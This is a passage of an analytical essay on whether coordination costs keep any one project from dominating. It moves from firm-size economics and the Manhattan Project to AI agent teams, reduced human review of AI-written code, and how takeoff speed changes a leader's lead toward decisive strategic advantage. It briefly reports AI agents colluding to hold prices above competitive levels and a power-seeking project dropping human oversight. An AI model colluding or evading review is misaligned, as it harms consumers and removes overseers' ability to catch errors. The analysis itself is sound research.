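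This explains why no firm employs everyone, but it doesn't show that no firm can outgrow the rest. A firm that has reached its size limit can still buy whatever it doesn't make, so it can be far richer than its suppliers. Technology can also change the limit. Coase noted that the telephone would make firms larger if it mainly reduced the cost of managing people, and smaller if it mainly reduced the cost of using markets.

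Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with what people at the centre can't know. His *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. This knowledge is local and soon out of date, and statistics sent to a central office leave it out because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. A market can use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users use less, though hardly any of them know why.

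Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge available. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for a project trying to run a whole economy than for one trying to win a research race. A leading project can gather most of the experts it needs to build a better missile defence, but running an economy also takes local knowledge, such as what each shipper knows, that no project can gather in one place.

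### Counting conversations

A project of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs six minutes of conversation a week. In a team of 201, each person spends 20 hours a week talking, and the team gets the most done at about this size. In a team of 401, talking takes up all 40 hours.

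Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on software projects. He distinguished it from the effort of training, which rises only in proportion to the number of newcomers. People picking cotton hardly need to talk, so twice as many can pick twice as much, but programmers have to make their work fit together. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted that this was an oversimplification.

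Brooks also reports figures that Joel Aron of IBM collected from nine large systems. Programmers each wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where they interacted very little, 5,000 where they interacted somewhat and 1,500 where they interacted a lot. Aron sorted the work by how much interaction it required, not by the number of people, so his figures show how much productivity falls when people divide closely connected work, not that every large project is inefficient.

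Large organisations avoid most of these conversations by using a hierarchy. Suppose 1,000 people form 100 teams of ten. The leaders of every ten teams form a group, and the heads of those ten groups form a final group. If people talk only within their own team or group, there are 4,500 + 450 + 45 = 4,995 pairs, 1% of the original number. But a worker who needs something from a distant team has to send the request through four other people.

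### What a hierarchy loses

Messages change as people pass them on. The economist Oliver Williamson built a theory of firm size on this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his description of an experiment in which a picture of an owl became recognisably a cat after eighteen people redrew it, each copying the previous version.

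In Williamson's model, *α* is the fraction of a manager's intentions that a subordinate carries out, *s* is the number of subordinates per manager and *n* is the number of levels. If the same fraction gets through at every level, the people at the bottom carry out

*A* = *α*^(*n* − 1)

of what the top manager wanted, and output is proportional to (*αs*)^(*n* − 1). With ten subordinates per manager and *α* = 0.9, a project with 1,000 workers at the bottom has four levels and carries out 73% of the top manager's intentions. A project with a million workers has seven levels and carries out 53%. A thousand separate projects of 1,000 workers would therefore produce about 37% more than a single project of a million.

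That penalty is surprisingly small. Each new level multiplies the workers by ten and the output by nine, so output keeps rising, but eventually the extra output no longer pays for the extra staff. If *α* is only 0.5, the thousand separate projects produce eight times as much as the single giant project. So the strength of the argument depends heavily on how much output is lost at each level.

How much control is lost between levels of management seems to depend on what managers try to control. In *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, which used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, control over how people work hardly carried over from one level to the next, while control over their results passed through three levels with relatively little loss. An AI laboratory can easily measure some results, such as a model's test scores, but not whether a line of research will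 prove useful in two years, so its managers probably lose more control over that research.

Economists also disagree about whether hierarchy limits size at all. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that it doesn't if employees can't tell when somebody is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, and conclude from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. But we can't learn from a simulation how long that takes, and the Catholic Church has had a hierarchy for well over a thousand years.

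Williamson's losses occur even when everybody wants the same thing, but people on a project often have different goals. For example, each team on OS/360 had a limit on how much memory its program could use. Some programmers who were over the limit moved their data into a neighbour's space, and others split their programs into pieces that the computer had to keep fetching from disk. They met their own targets but slowed the whole system. In the first simulation, one compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, handled only five statements a minute.

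Managers can make this worse. Dessein and Holden (2021) model managers who enjoy power for its own sake and find that they keep too many decisions to themselves. In the model, this leads to smaller firms with fewer levels.

Employees also avoid coordination when it takes too much effort. The software blog Surfing Complexity (2026) uses this to explain why large organisations often have several systems that seem to do the same job. Working within one's own department is easier than reaching agreement with another. A large project that works this way duplicates effort much as separate rivals do.

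### The cost of secrecy

A project that keeps its advances secret has to restrict useful conversations. On the Manhattan Project, according to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs, and nobody could travel between sites without permission from General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Scientists objected, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on an exception: weekly talks at which its senior scientists could discuss one another's problems.

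The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that secrecy slowed one group at Los Alamos. Young technicians were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months. These figures are from Feynman's memory, and part of the improvement came from a new way of running several problems at once, so the ninefold difference can't be attributed to secrecy alone.

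Secrets are also harder to keep in large projects. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) estimates the total at about half a million before the bombs fell, roughly four times the project's peak staff. In an average month, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, left and had to be replaced. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the Army's own history, which counts more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage.

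The worst leaks went to the Soviet Union. The Army's investigators didn't realise that this wartime ally was determined to steal the project's secrets, according to *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (The New York Times, 2014). Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviets the plutonium design, worked at Los Alamos, the one site where scientists talked fairly freely. Groves's compartments probably kept most of his half million workers from knowing anything so valuable, but extending them to Los Alamos would have slowed the scientists solving the hardest problems.

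The Manhattan Project is still awkward evidence for the argument that coordination costs hold back large projects, because it succeeded. It went from little more than a plan in late 1942 to a tested bomb in July 1945, and the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) calls it the organisational model for later American "big science". German nuclear physicists worked in several groups that competed for the same uranium and heavy water and never got close to a bomb, though they also had far less money.

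The Manhattan Project worked partly because most of its people did work that was easy to divide. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the organisation to a large construction company that let contracts, hired subcontractors and built whole towns. Wellerstein's figures put at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and its related sites. A very large project can therefore depend on a fairly small group for the part that is hardest to coordinate.

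### Do large groups really produce less?

Research groups seem to become less productive per person as they grow. A 2015 study of 398 British research leaders in the life sciences, by Isabelle Cook and two colleagues, found that doubling a group's size less than doubled its publications. A 2019 analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, found that small teams more often produced work that changed the direction of a field, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Neither study assigned people to teams at random, and some problems need a large team from the start.

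Economists often cite computer chips as another example of diminishing returns to research. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this is weak evidence about coordination costs, because the problems may simply have become harder, which would slow a thousand small projects as well as one large one.

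Very large organisations persist, too. Canback, in *Limits of Firm Size*, quotes the economist George Stigler's point that if size were a great advantage, small companies would soon disappear. By the same reasoning, giant companies should disappear if size were a great disadvantage, yet Walmart employs about two million people and has been among the world's largest companies for decades. Its stores do similar work and rarely need to consult one another, so Walmart is better evidence about work that divides easily than about research.

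AI research has also moved towards larger teams. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors in 2020, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000. The long list probably reflects generous rules about credit as well as a bigger team. Still, Google's size did not stop it from remaining one of the few companies building the best models. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with about 200 authors on its R1 paper, though OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

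Large projects have an advantage in training that doesn't depend on how well people cooperate. A company with ten times the compute can train a larger model on more data, and ten smaller companies can't reproduce that model by combining their finished ones. This helps explain why a few companies build most frontier models. None of them has yet pulled far ahead of the others, but that doesn't show that coordination costs hold them back, because several can afford training on a similar scale.

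### Rivals have to coordinate as well

The argument that coordination costs keep any single project from outgrowing the rest compares a large project with the combined output of its rivals, which nobody controls. Brooks cites studies in which programming effort rose with the 1.5th power of program length, so ten times the effort produced a program only 4.6 times as long. Suppose research teams follow the same rule, and a project with 1,000 people produces 100 units of work. A project with 10,000 people then produces 464 units, which is less than the 1,000 units from ten separate 1,000-person projects combined, but more than four times as much as any one of them.

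Together, the separate projects appear to be more than twice as productive as the leader. But ten teams that each write a small operating system haven't produced a large one, and rivals that keep secrets may make the same discoveries ten times over. To use their combined strength against the leader, they have to share their work and fit it together, which brings back the coordination costs they avoided by staying separate. In this example, they stay ahead of the leader only if they lose less than 54% of their output to duplication and disagreement.

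Coase's costs of using a market apply to such a coalition. Its members have to find out what each can offer, negotiate terms and allow for events they can't foresee. An employer can respond to such events by giving new instructions, but a sovereign state or a rival company is unlikely to accept them. Secrets are also hard to trade, because a buyer can't judge what a secret is worth without learning it, and then has less reason to pay.

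Even close allies find it difficult to share research. In January 1943 the United States sharply restricted what it told British scientists about the atomic bomb, and full cooperation did not resume until Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement that August. Britain and America shared an enemy and a language, and the British effort was much smaller. A coalition of several equals competing against a leading AI project would probably have more to disagree about.

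Airbus shows that rivals can succeed together if they have enough time. European aircraft makers formed it as a consortium in 1970 because none of them could match Boeing alone. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, two years after becoming a single company. But German and French engineers were still using incompatible versions of their design software when they built the A380, and the resulting wiring problems helped delay it by about two years.

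Rivals that can each defend themselves, as a state with a secure nuclear deterrent can, don't need to pool their work, so it doesn't matter that they duplicate each other's research. Comparing the leader with the rest of the world combined is most relevant to weaker actors that can check the leader only by acting together.

### How much larger would the leader have to be?

The formulas give a rough answer for a leader facing ten equal rivals that share everything without loss, which is the best case for the rivals. The table shows how many people the leader would need, relative to the rivals' combined staff, to match their combined output.

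| Output when staff grow tenfold | Basis | Leader's staff, compared with all ten rivals combined |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | Williamson's formula with *α* = 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 5 times | Williamson's formula with *α* = 0.5 | 2.7 times |
| 4.6 times | Brooks's programming figures | 3.2 times |

Even the first row would be very hard to achieve with human workers. A leader more than eleven times the size of each rival would have to hire most of the people in its field, and wages would rise steeply as it tried. For human organisations, the shortage of skilled people may therefore do as much as coordination costs to prevent domination. (A leader that could run AI workers instead would not face the same shortage.)

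The argument from coordination costs is strongest when the work is closely connected, results are hard to measure and success depends on local knowledge. It also requires rivals that are strong enough to compete separately, or that lose little by working together. It is much weaker when the leading project can divide most of its work into independent parts and leave the rest to a few thousand experts, especially if its rivals must first agree on who will lead them.

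## Would advanced AI lower those coordination costs?

Most of those coordination costs arise because the workers are human. People want different things than their employers do, take years to train and exchange information slowly. A project that ran on copies of one AI system might avoid many of these costs, and could then grow past the size at which a human organisation stops growing.

The computer engineer Wei Dai made an early version of this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Dai first explains that larger companies are often more efficient because they spread fixed costs over more sales, and because some products become more useful as more people use them. Mergers between monopolies can also help. If a steel monopoly buys the only carmaker, it can supply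 the steel at cost instead of adding a markup, so more cars get built. But companies eventually stop growing, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people.

If every worker were an AI that faithfully tried to do what the chief executive wanted, Dai thinks almost all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear, including supervision, office politics and hiding information from the boss. On efficiency alone, he could see no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* adds that some countries might put all their industries under a single AI, loyal to a leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused.

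The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that complexity might be a bigger problem than conflicting aims. In the large companies where he had worked, the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, and loyal AI workers could have the same problem. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who intervened only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were a bigger problem than the ones he had raised. Dai remained somewhat doubtful, because Robin Hanson had remarked that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai also noted that many intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, which he called a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

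The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develops the idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A company could train one superb AI engineer and run a million copies, or replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive. Each copy could pass what it learned to the rest. Patel gives this scenario a 25% chance of being roughly right, and he doesn't think it has to lead to one firm owning everything. A company's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want.

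### Which costs would copying remove?

Training costs would fall the most, since a company could train a system once and then copy it onto every chip it had. Conflicts between workers would also fall if the copies had the same goals and kept them. If AI managers got 99% of their intentions carried out at each level instead of 90%, then under Williamson's formula the advantage of a thousand small projects over one giant project would shrink from 37% to 3%.

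Faster communication also raises the limit on a project's size but doesn't remove it. If each pair of workers needed to talk for six seconds a week instead of six minutes, the best size for a team without a hierarchy would rise from about 200 to about 12,000.

All of this assumes that the copies share their owner's goals. If one copy's goals are flawed, so are all the others', and the owner faces one large conflict of interest instead of many small ones. Agents can also coordinate without being told to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which independent AI agents colluded to keep prices above the competitive level.

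Copying is also less help in sharing what agents learn after they are copied. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once (its context), so two copies that spend a week on different jobs must each summarise what they learned before the other can use it. Patel expects AI systems to exchange their internal representations directly, which would lose less information than a written summary. But each copy would still have to work out which of a million other copies' discoveries mattered to its own task.

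Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes if they share the same blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the faults in a program. Three reviewers who err independently would together miss 0.1% of them, but three copies that overlook the same faults would still miss 10%. A large project could use several different models as reviewers, but it would lose some of the advantages of identical workers.

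The other cost that might remain is Hayek's, the difficulty of getting local knowledge to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Let *λ* be the factor by which central direction raises the return on a manager's efforts, and let *a* be the share of the ordinary return that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

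*λ* > 1 + 3*a*.

A manager who could get 20% of the return alone should give up ownership if central direction raises the return by more than 60%. This holds only if headquarters can obtain what the manager knows. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model, which matches Hayek's conclusion.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes much more of this knowledge transferable. A local shopkeeper might once have known best which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such patterns in its checkout data. Their argument is convincing for knowledge that leaves a record. But people who make a living from what they know have a reason to keep it to themselves. The shipper in Hayek's example would be unlikely to share his list of half-empty ships with a system that was about to replace him.

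### What happens when agents work in teams?

The most careful test so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single AI agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In a centralised team, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated. A hybrid team combined a central agent with some direct discussion. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

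| Task | Tasks solved by one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

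(The changes are relative, so the best teams solved about 63% of the financial tasks.) The average effect across all tasks and kinds of team was almost exactly zero.

Financial analysis suited teams because the work is easy to divide. One agent could study the news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any of them could see the inventory immediately. The team used up much of its budget on messages.

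Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This result held up best under stricter statistical tests. If it continues to hold, better models will gain less from teamwork on today's tasks, though a project trying to outdo the rest of the world would presumably work on much harder ones.

Communication grew quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that *n* agents use as

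*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Doubling a fairly large team would multiply the turns by about 3.3, close to the fourfold rise in the number of pairs of agents. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about seven for a single agent. It is a rough guide because it averages over very different arrangements. For example, three independent agents used 11 turns, while three debating agents used 26.

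The study also measured how errors spread. Coordination failures multiplied wasted work by 17.2 in teams of independent agents, and by 4.4 when a central agent checked the results. Failure rates rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, depending on the kind of team. Mixing different models, which might have helped with shared blind spots, brought little benefit in a small trial on web searches. Mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

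These results show that AI agents have coordination costs even when they are copies of one model with no conflicting interests. They are weaker evidence about whether such costs would stop a giant project. Every team shared the computing budget of a single agent, so adding members left each with less computing power for its own reasoning. A project with most of the world's chips could give every copy a full budget. The largest teams also had only nine agents, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Kim and colleagues note that agents that shared internal representations instead of writing messages might scale differently.

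*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a later experiment in which teams of agents built web applications, with a budget that grew with the team. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of that text. The experiment measured how much text the agents processed, not how good their applications were, so larger teams could still be worthwhile for an owner who cares more about results than cost. It also doesn't rule out a hierarchy of small teams, which is how human organisations get round the same limit.

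### When people have to check the work

At companies that already use AI agents, people still have to approve and combine what the agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 software developers at a company with a mandate to double productivity using AI. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that are normally reviewed before they take effect. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

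The company coped mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of the same size to get from the first human review to acceptance.

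*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. That increase is small, and the volume of AI-written code probably adds much more to reviewers' work than the extra rounds for each piece.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's account, these developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

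The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that AI effort and human effort are poor substitutes, so whichever is scarcer holds back the whole. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If we assume for illustration that both kinds of effort count equally, that figure gives

output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. If AI effort grew without limit while human effort stayed the same, output would rise by only 26%. If both doubled, output would double.

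So a project full of AI workers would gain little from running more of them as long as people had to do the remaining steps. If AI could do those steps as well, the limit would disappear. The estimate of 0.25 describes the tools of the past few years, so we can't use it to predict when that will happen. Review may also be only part of the explanation. Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. A developer who expects no extra users has little reason to release more software, even if review is fast.

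A project seeking power might drop human review sooner than a cautious company would. That would let it move faster, but it would also act on undetected errors and trust unmonitored agents.

### Cheaper markets

AI could also lower the cost of dealing with other firms, which by Coase's reasoning would make firms smaller. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* that many of the costs of using a market are labour costs. If an AI agent can find a supplier, agree a contract and check the goods for a few cents, a small company can buy services that previously only a large one could organise for itself.

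*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell complete AI services to accountants, lawyers or hospitals. Their customers used to buy the whole package because connecting separate parts and fixing the resulting errors cost more than the seller's markup. An agent that can assemble the parts cheaply removes much of the reason to buy the package. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the same pressure will shrink other firms too, but unevenly. For instance, a company that keeps its essential records in one complicated system would still find it expensive to move them and risky to depend on an outsider who controlled them.

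Accountability could also keep firms from splitting up. A hospital that uses an outside agent's diagnosis may remain responsible for it, while another company holds the evidence needed to check it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that this separation affects where firms draw their boundaries, even when agents make the purchase very cheap. Cheap agents also create new costs, including congestion (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025). For example, if applying for a job takes no effort or money, every agent can apply for every job, and employers have to sort through the applications.

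Knowledge could also flow away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that much of what makes a restaurant chain successful, such as its skill in marketing and managing supplies, is at headquarters. An independent owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as the chain does, and would have less reason to join it. Goldfarb says this depends on wide access to AI, which he thinks competition between several models would help secure.

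The two effects work against each other, so the outcome depends on which cost ends up lower. Suppose a service costs $100 to organise inside a company and $120 to buy. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $20 and the cost of buying to $15, the company should start buying the service. If the in-house cost falls to $5 instead, the company should keep the service in-house.

I think the second pattern is somewhat more likely for closely connected work such as AI research. Copies inside one company can share goals and secrets, while agents with different owners still have reasons to bargain hard and hide what they know. This difference might shrink, though. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes theoretical work in which agents that can read one another's source code make binding commitments and cooperate where self-interested people would not. For routine services that anyone can check, such as translation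 or bookkeeping, markets look stronger.

The size of firms is also an imperfect guide to who holds power. If thousands of tiny companies all rent one model, its owner has power over all of them. If several rivals have similar models and enough chips, each can use copies to become very large, and they can still check one another. If Dai is right, one obstacle to domination would go away, but a leader would still need better AI or far more computing power than its rivals to get ahead of them.

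### Which findings would decide between the two?

Larger experiments could test whether copies avoid the coordination costs that limit human projects. Researchers could give the same open-ended research problem to one group of 1,000 agents and to ten separate groups of 100. The ten groups combined would get as much computing power as the single group, and every agent would have enough to work properly. If the single group regularly produced more, after discounting duplicate discoveries among the smaller groups, Dai's case would be much stronger. If the separate groups produced more even with the newest models, coordination costs would probably limit AI projects too.

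Software companies could show whether human review is a temporary limit. The company with the productivity mandate already lets AI approve some changes without human review. If releases at companies like this rise as fast as commits, without more faults reaching users, then AI can take over the checking. If faults rise as human review declines, that would suggest people are still the bottleneck.

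To find out whether agents favour large firms or markets, economists could measure how much of what a company sells it makes itself. This is a better measure than the number of employees, which could fall in either case. If the companies that use agents most bought more from outsiders and stayed in one line of business, that would support *The Headless Firm*. If they bought less and expanded into other industries, that would support Dai, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find that early evidence mostly fits these predictions, but much of it concerns older information technology, so it can't yet show what effect agents have.

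## How does the speed of takeoff change the size of a lead?

Even if AI removed the limits on how large a project can grow, the leading project's rivals might have the same AI a few months later. How much the leader could do with those months depends on how fast everyone is improving. A lead can be measured in clock time, as the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or as a capability ratio, the leader's present level divided by the follower's. As improvement speeds up during takeoff, a follower can stay exactly four months behind and still go from nearly equal to far less capable.

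### Steady doubling

Suppose both actors double their capability every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind. The follower is now where the leader was *L* months ago. The leader has doubled *L*/*T* times since then, so

capability ratio = 2^(*L*/*T*).

The table shows what a four-month lead is worth at different speeds.

| Time that capability takes to double | Capability ratio with a four-month lead |
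|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 2.5 |
| 1 month | 16 |
| Half a month | 256 |

Capability here could be anything that doubles, such as the amount of research an actor does in a month. The ratio stays constant for as long as *T* does. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the American economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one and will stay that way if both grow at the same steady rate. Eight is three doublings, so if output doubles about every 30 years, as it has recently on Forethought's figures, Britain is 90 years behind. If both economies doubled every month, the same eightfold gap would put Britain three months behind.

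When progress speeds up, a lead can stay the same in months or as a ratio between leader and follower, but not both. Which one changes depends on where the follower's progress comes from.

### When growth feeds on itself

AI could make growth accelerate. If an economy can spend its output on building AI workers, and those workers produce more output, a larger economy has more to reinvest and grows at a faster rate. (Most economists don't expect a large acceleration, as Forethought acknowledges.) For countries that neither trade nor copy one another, Forethought uses the formula

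*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting level and *k* sets the overall speed. The growth rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table takes *k* = 1 and gives the leader a starting level of 1 and the follower 0.8.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
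| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 0.25 |

The clock-time lead, *L*, stays at 0.25 units because the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, just later. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows because the curve gets steeper. If *R* is the time left until the leader's output becomes infinite under the formula, the ratio is 1 + *L*/*R*, which rises without limit as *R* shrinks.

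No real economy can become infinite, so growth would eventually level off. The follower would reach the same ceiling a little later, and the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's would fall back towards 1. The leader's overwhelming advantage would therefore last only about as long as its lead in calendar time, unless it used that time to stop the follower.

Growth might also slow because the easy discoveries run out. Suppose the leader is at 10, the follower is at 8 and each gains 1 a month, so the follower is two months behind. Ninety months later they are at 100 and 98. The follower is still two months behind, but the ratio between them has fallen from 1.25 to 1.02. A fixed lag in months is dangerous only if growth is fast or accelerating.

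### Adding copying

These examples assume that the follower makes all its own progress. If it can also copy the leader, it is never further behind than the copying lag, which is the time it needs to match a level the leader has reached. Copying therefore limits the clock-time lead but not the ratio.

Suppose capability doubles every six months and a follower takes four months to copy the leader. The leader is then 1.6 times as capable as the follower. If progress becomes 12 times as fast, capability doubles every half month. The leader becomes 256 times as capable as the follower if copying still takes four months, but stays 1.6 times as capable if copying also becomes 12 times as fast and the lag falls to ten days.

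AI would probably speed up some parts of a follower's effort to catch up more than others. It could help the follower read stolen code, run experiments and write training examples, but it would do less to speed up recruiting an insider or getting chips delivered.

Training a new leading model also takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose training accounts for three months of the four-month lag and stays that long, while the remaining month becomes 12 times as fast. The lag then falls only to 3.1 months, and the ratio is about 72. But this example overstates the lead, because the leader has to train its models too. If each new model took three months, the leader could double its capability every half month only if each model were 64 times as capable as the last, or if it could improve its models without retraining them. A method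 that shortened the leader's training would also help any follower that learned it.

If a follower steals model weights, its lag depends mostly on how often it succeeds. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month and a theft succeeds every three months. A follower that relies entirely on theft matches the leader right after each theft and falls to one-eighth of the leader's capability just before the next.

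### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of a few months or years could be decisive when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. His argument also depended on a project keeping such a lead for several years. He withdrew that part in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

In Kokotajlo's model, several projects discover ideas. Each project can hoard an idea or make it public, and it progresses at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards everything, the leader discovers more each month than the follower, so its lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them increases, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is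 still three seconds ahead at the top.

Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. In the comparison with cars, the public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

Suppose the leader gains 90 public ideas and 10 of its own each month, while the follower gains the same 90 and finds 9 of its own. The leader has 3,000 ideas and the follower has 2,700, so the follower is about three months behind. If everyone then becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 990 ideas a month, and the 300-idea gap puts it only nine days behind. After a year at this speed, the gap has grown to 420 ideas, but the follower is still only 13 days behind, and the capability ratio has fallen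 from 1.11 to 1.03.

Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching one to thirty years would have been in the 20th century. The leader might also attract more investors and skilled staff, learn from more users, or lobby for rules that keep competitors out, but he thinks these effects would have to be very strong to make up for the shrinkage.

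The result depends heavily on how much the leader finds for itself. Suppose it finds 30 of its 100 monthly ideas while the follower finds 10, and both still get the other 70 from public sources. When everyone becomes ten times as fast, the follower's lag drops from almost four months to 11 days. But the gap now grows by 200 ideas a month, and within a year the follower is more than three months behind again. Kokotajlo gave no calculation, but this may be why he still thought that one company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

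An idea counts as public here if rivals get it by any route, including theft. One commenter suggested that technology might accelerate much more than leaks and spying, which depend partly on people. The leader could then keep a larger share of its ideas private. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinkage of the lead. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

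### Does dominance depend on ideas or time?

Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. If so, the correction matters much less, because the leader in the example ends the year with more hoarded ideas than it started with. Kokotajlo replied that this might be right. His model had assumed that dominance requires a certain lead in time, which shrinks as progress speeds up, and he admitted this was clumsy. If the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, he thought, that would strikingly confirm a better model, but he had no such data.

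What the leader wants to do with its lead makes a difference. In a contest of general strength, such as who can build more drones or run more AI researchers, the capability ratio matters most. If the leader is relying on one invention that its rivals lack, time matters more. Suppose one of the 420 hoarded ideas is a new way to break into military networks, and the attack takes three days. A lead of 13 days is enough. If the idea is a better missile defence that takes a year to build, rivals could start building their own less than two weeks after the leader. (They might still be unable to afford it.)

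A third commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. Each new line of work might progress quickly at first and then level off, and different actors would start with different lines. A follower could then be close behind on average but dangerously far behind in one field.

### Christiano's case for close runners-up

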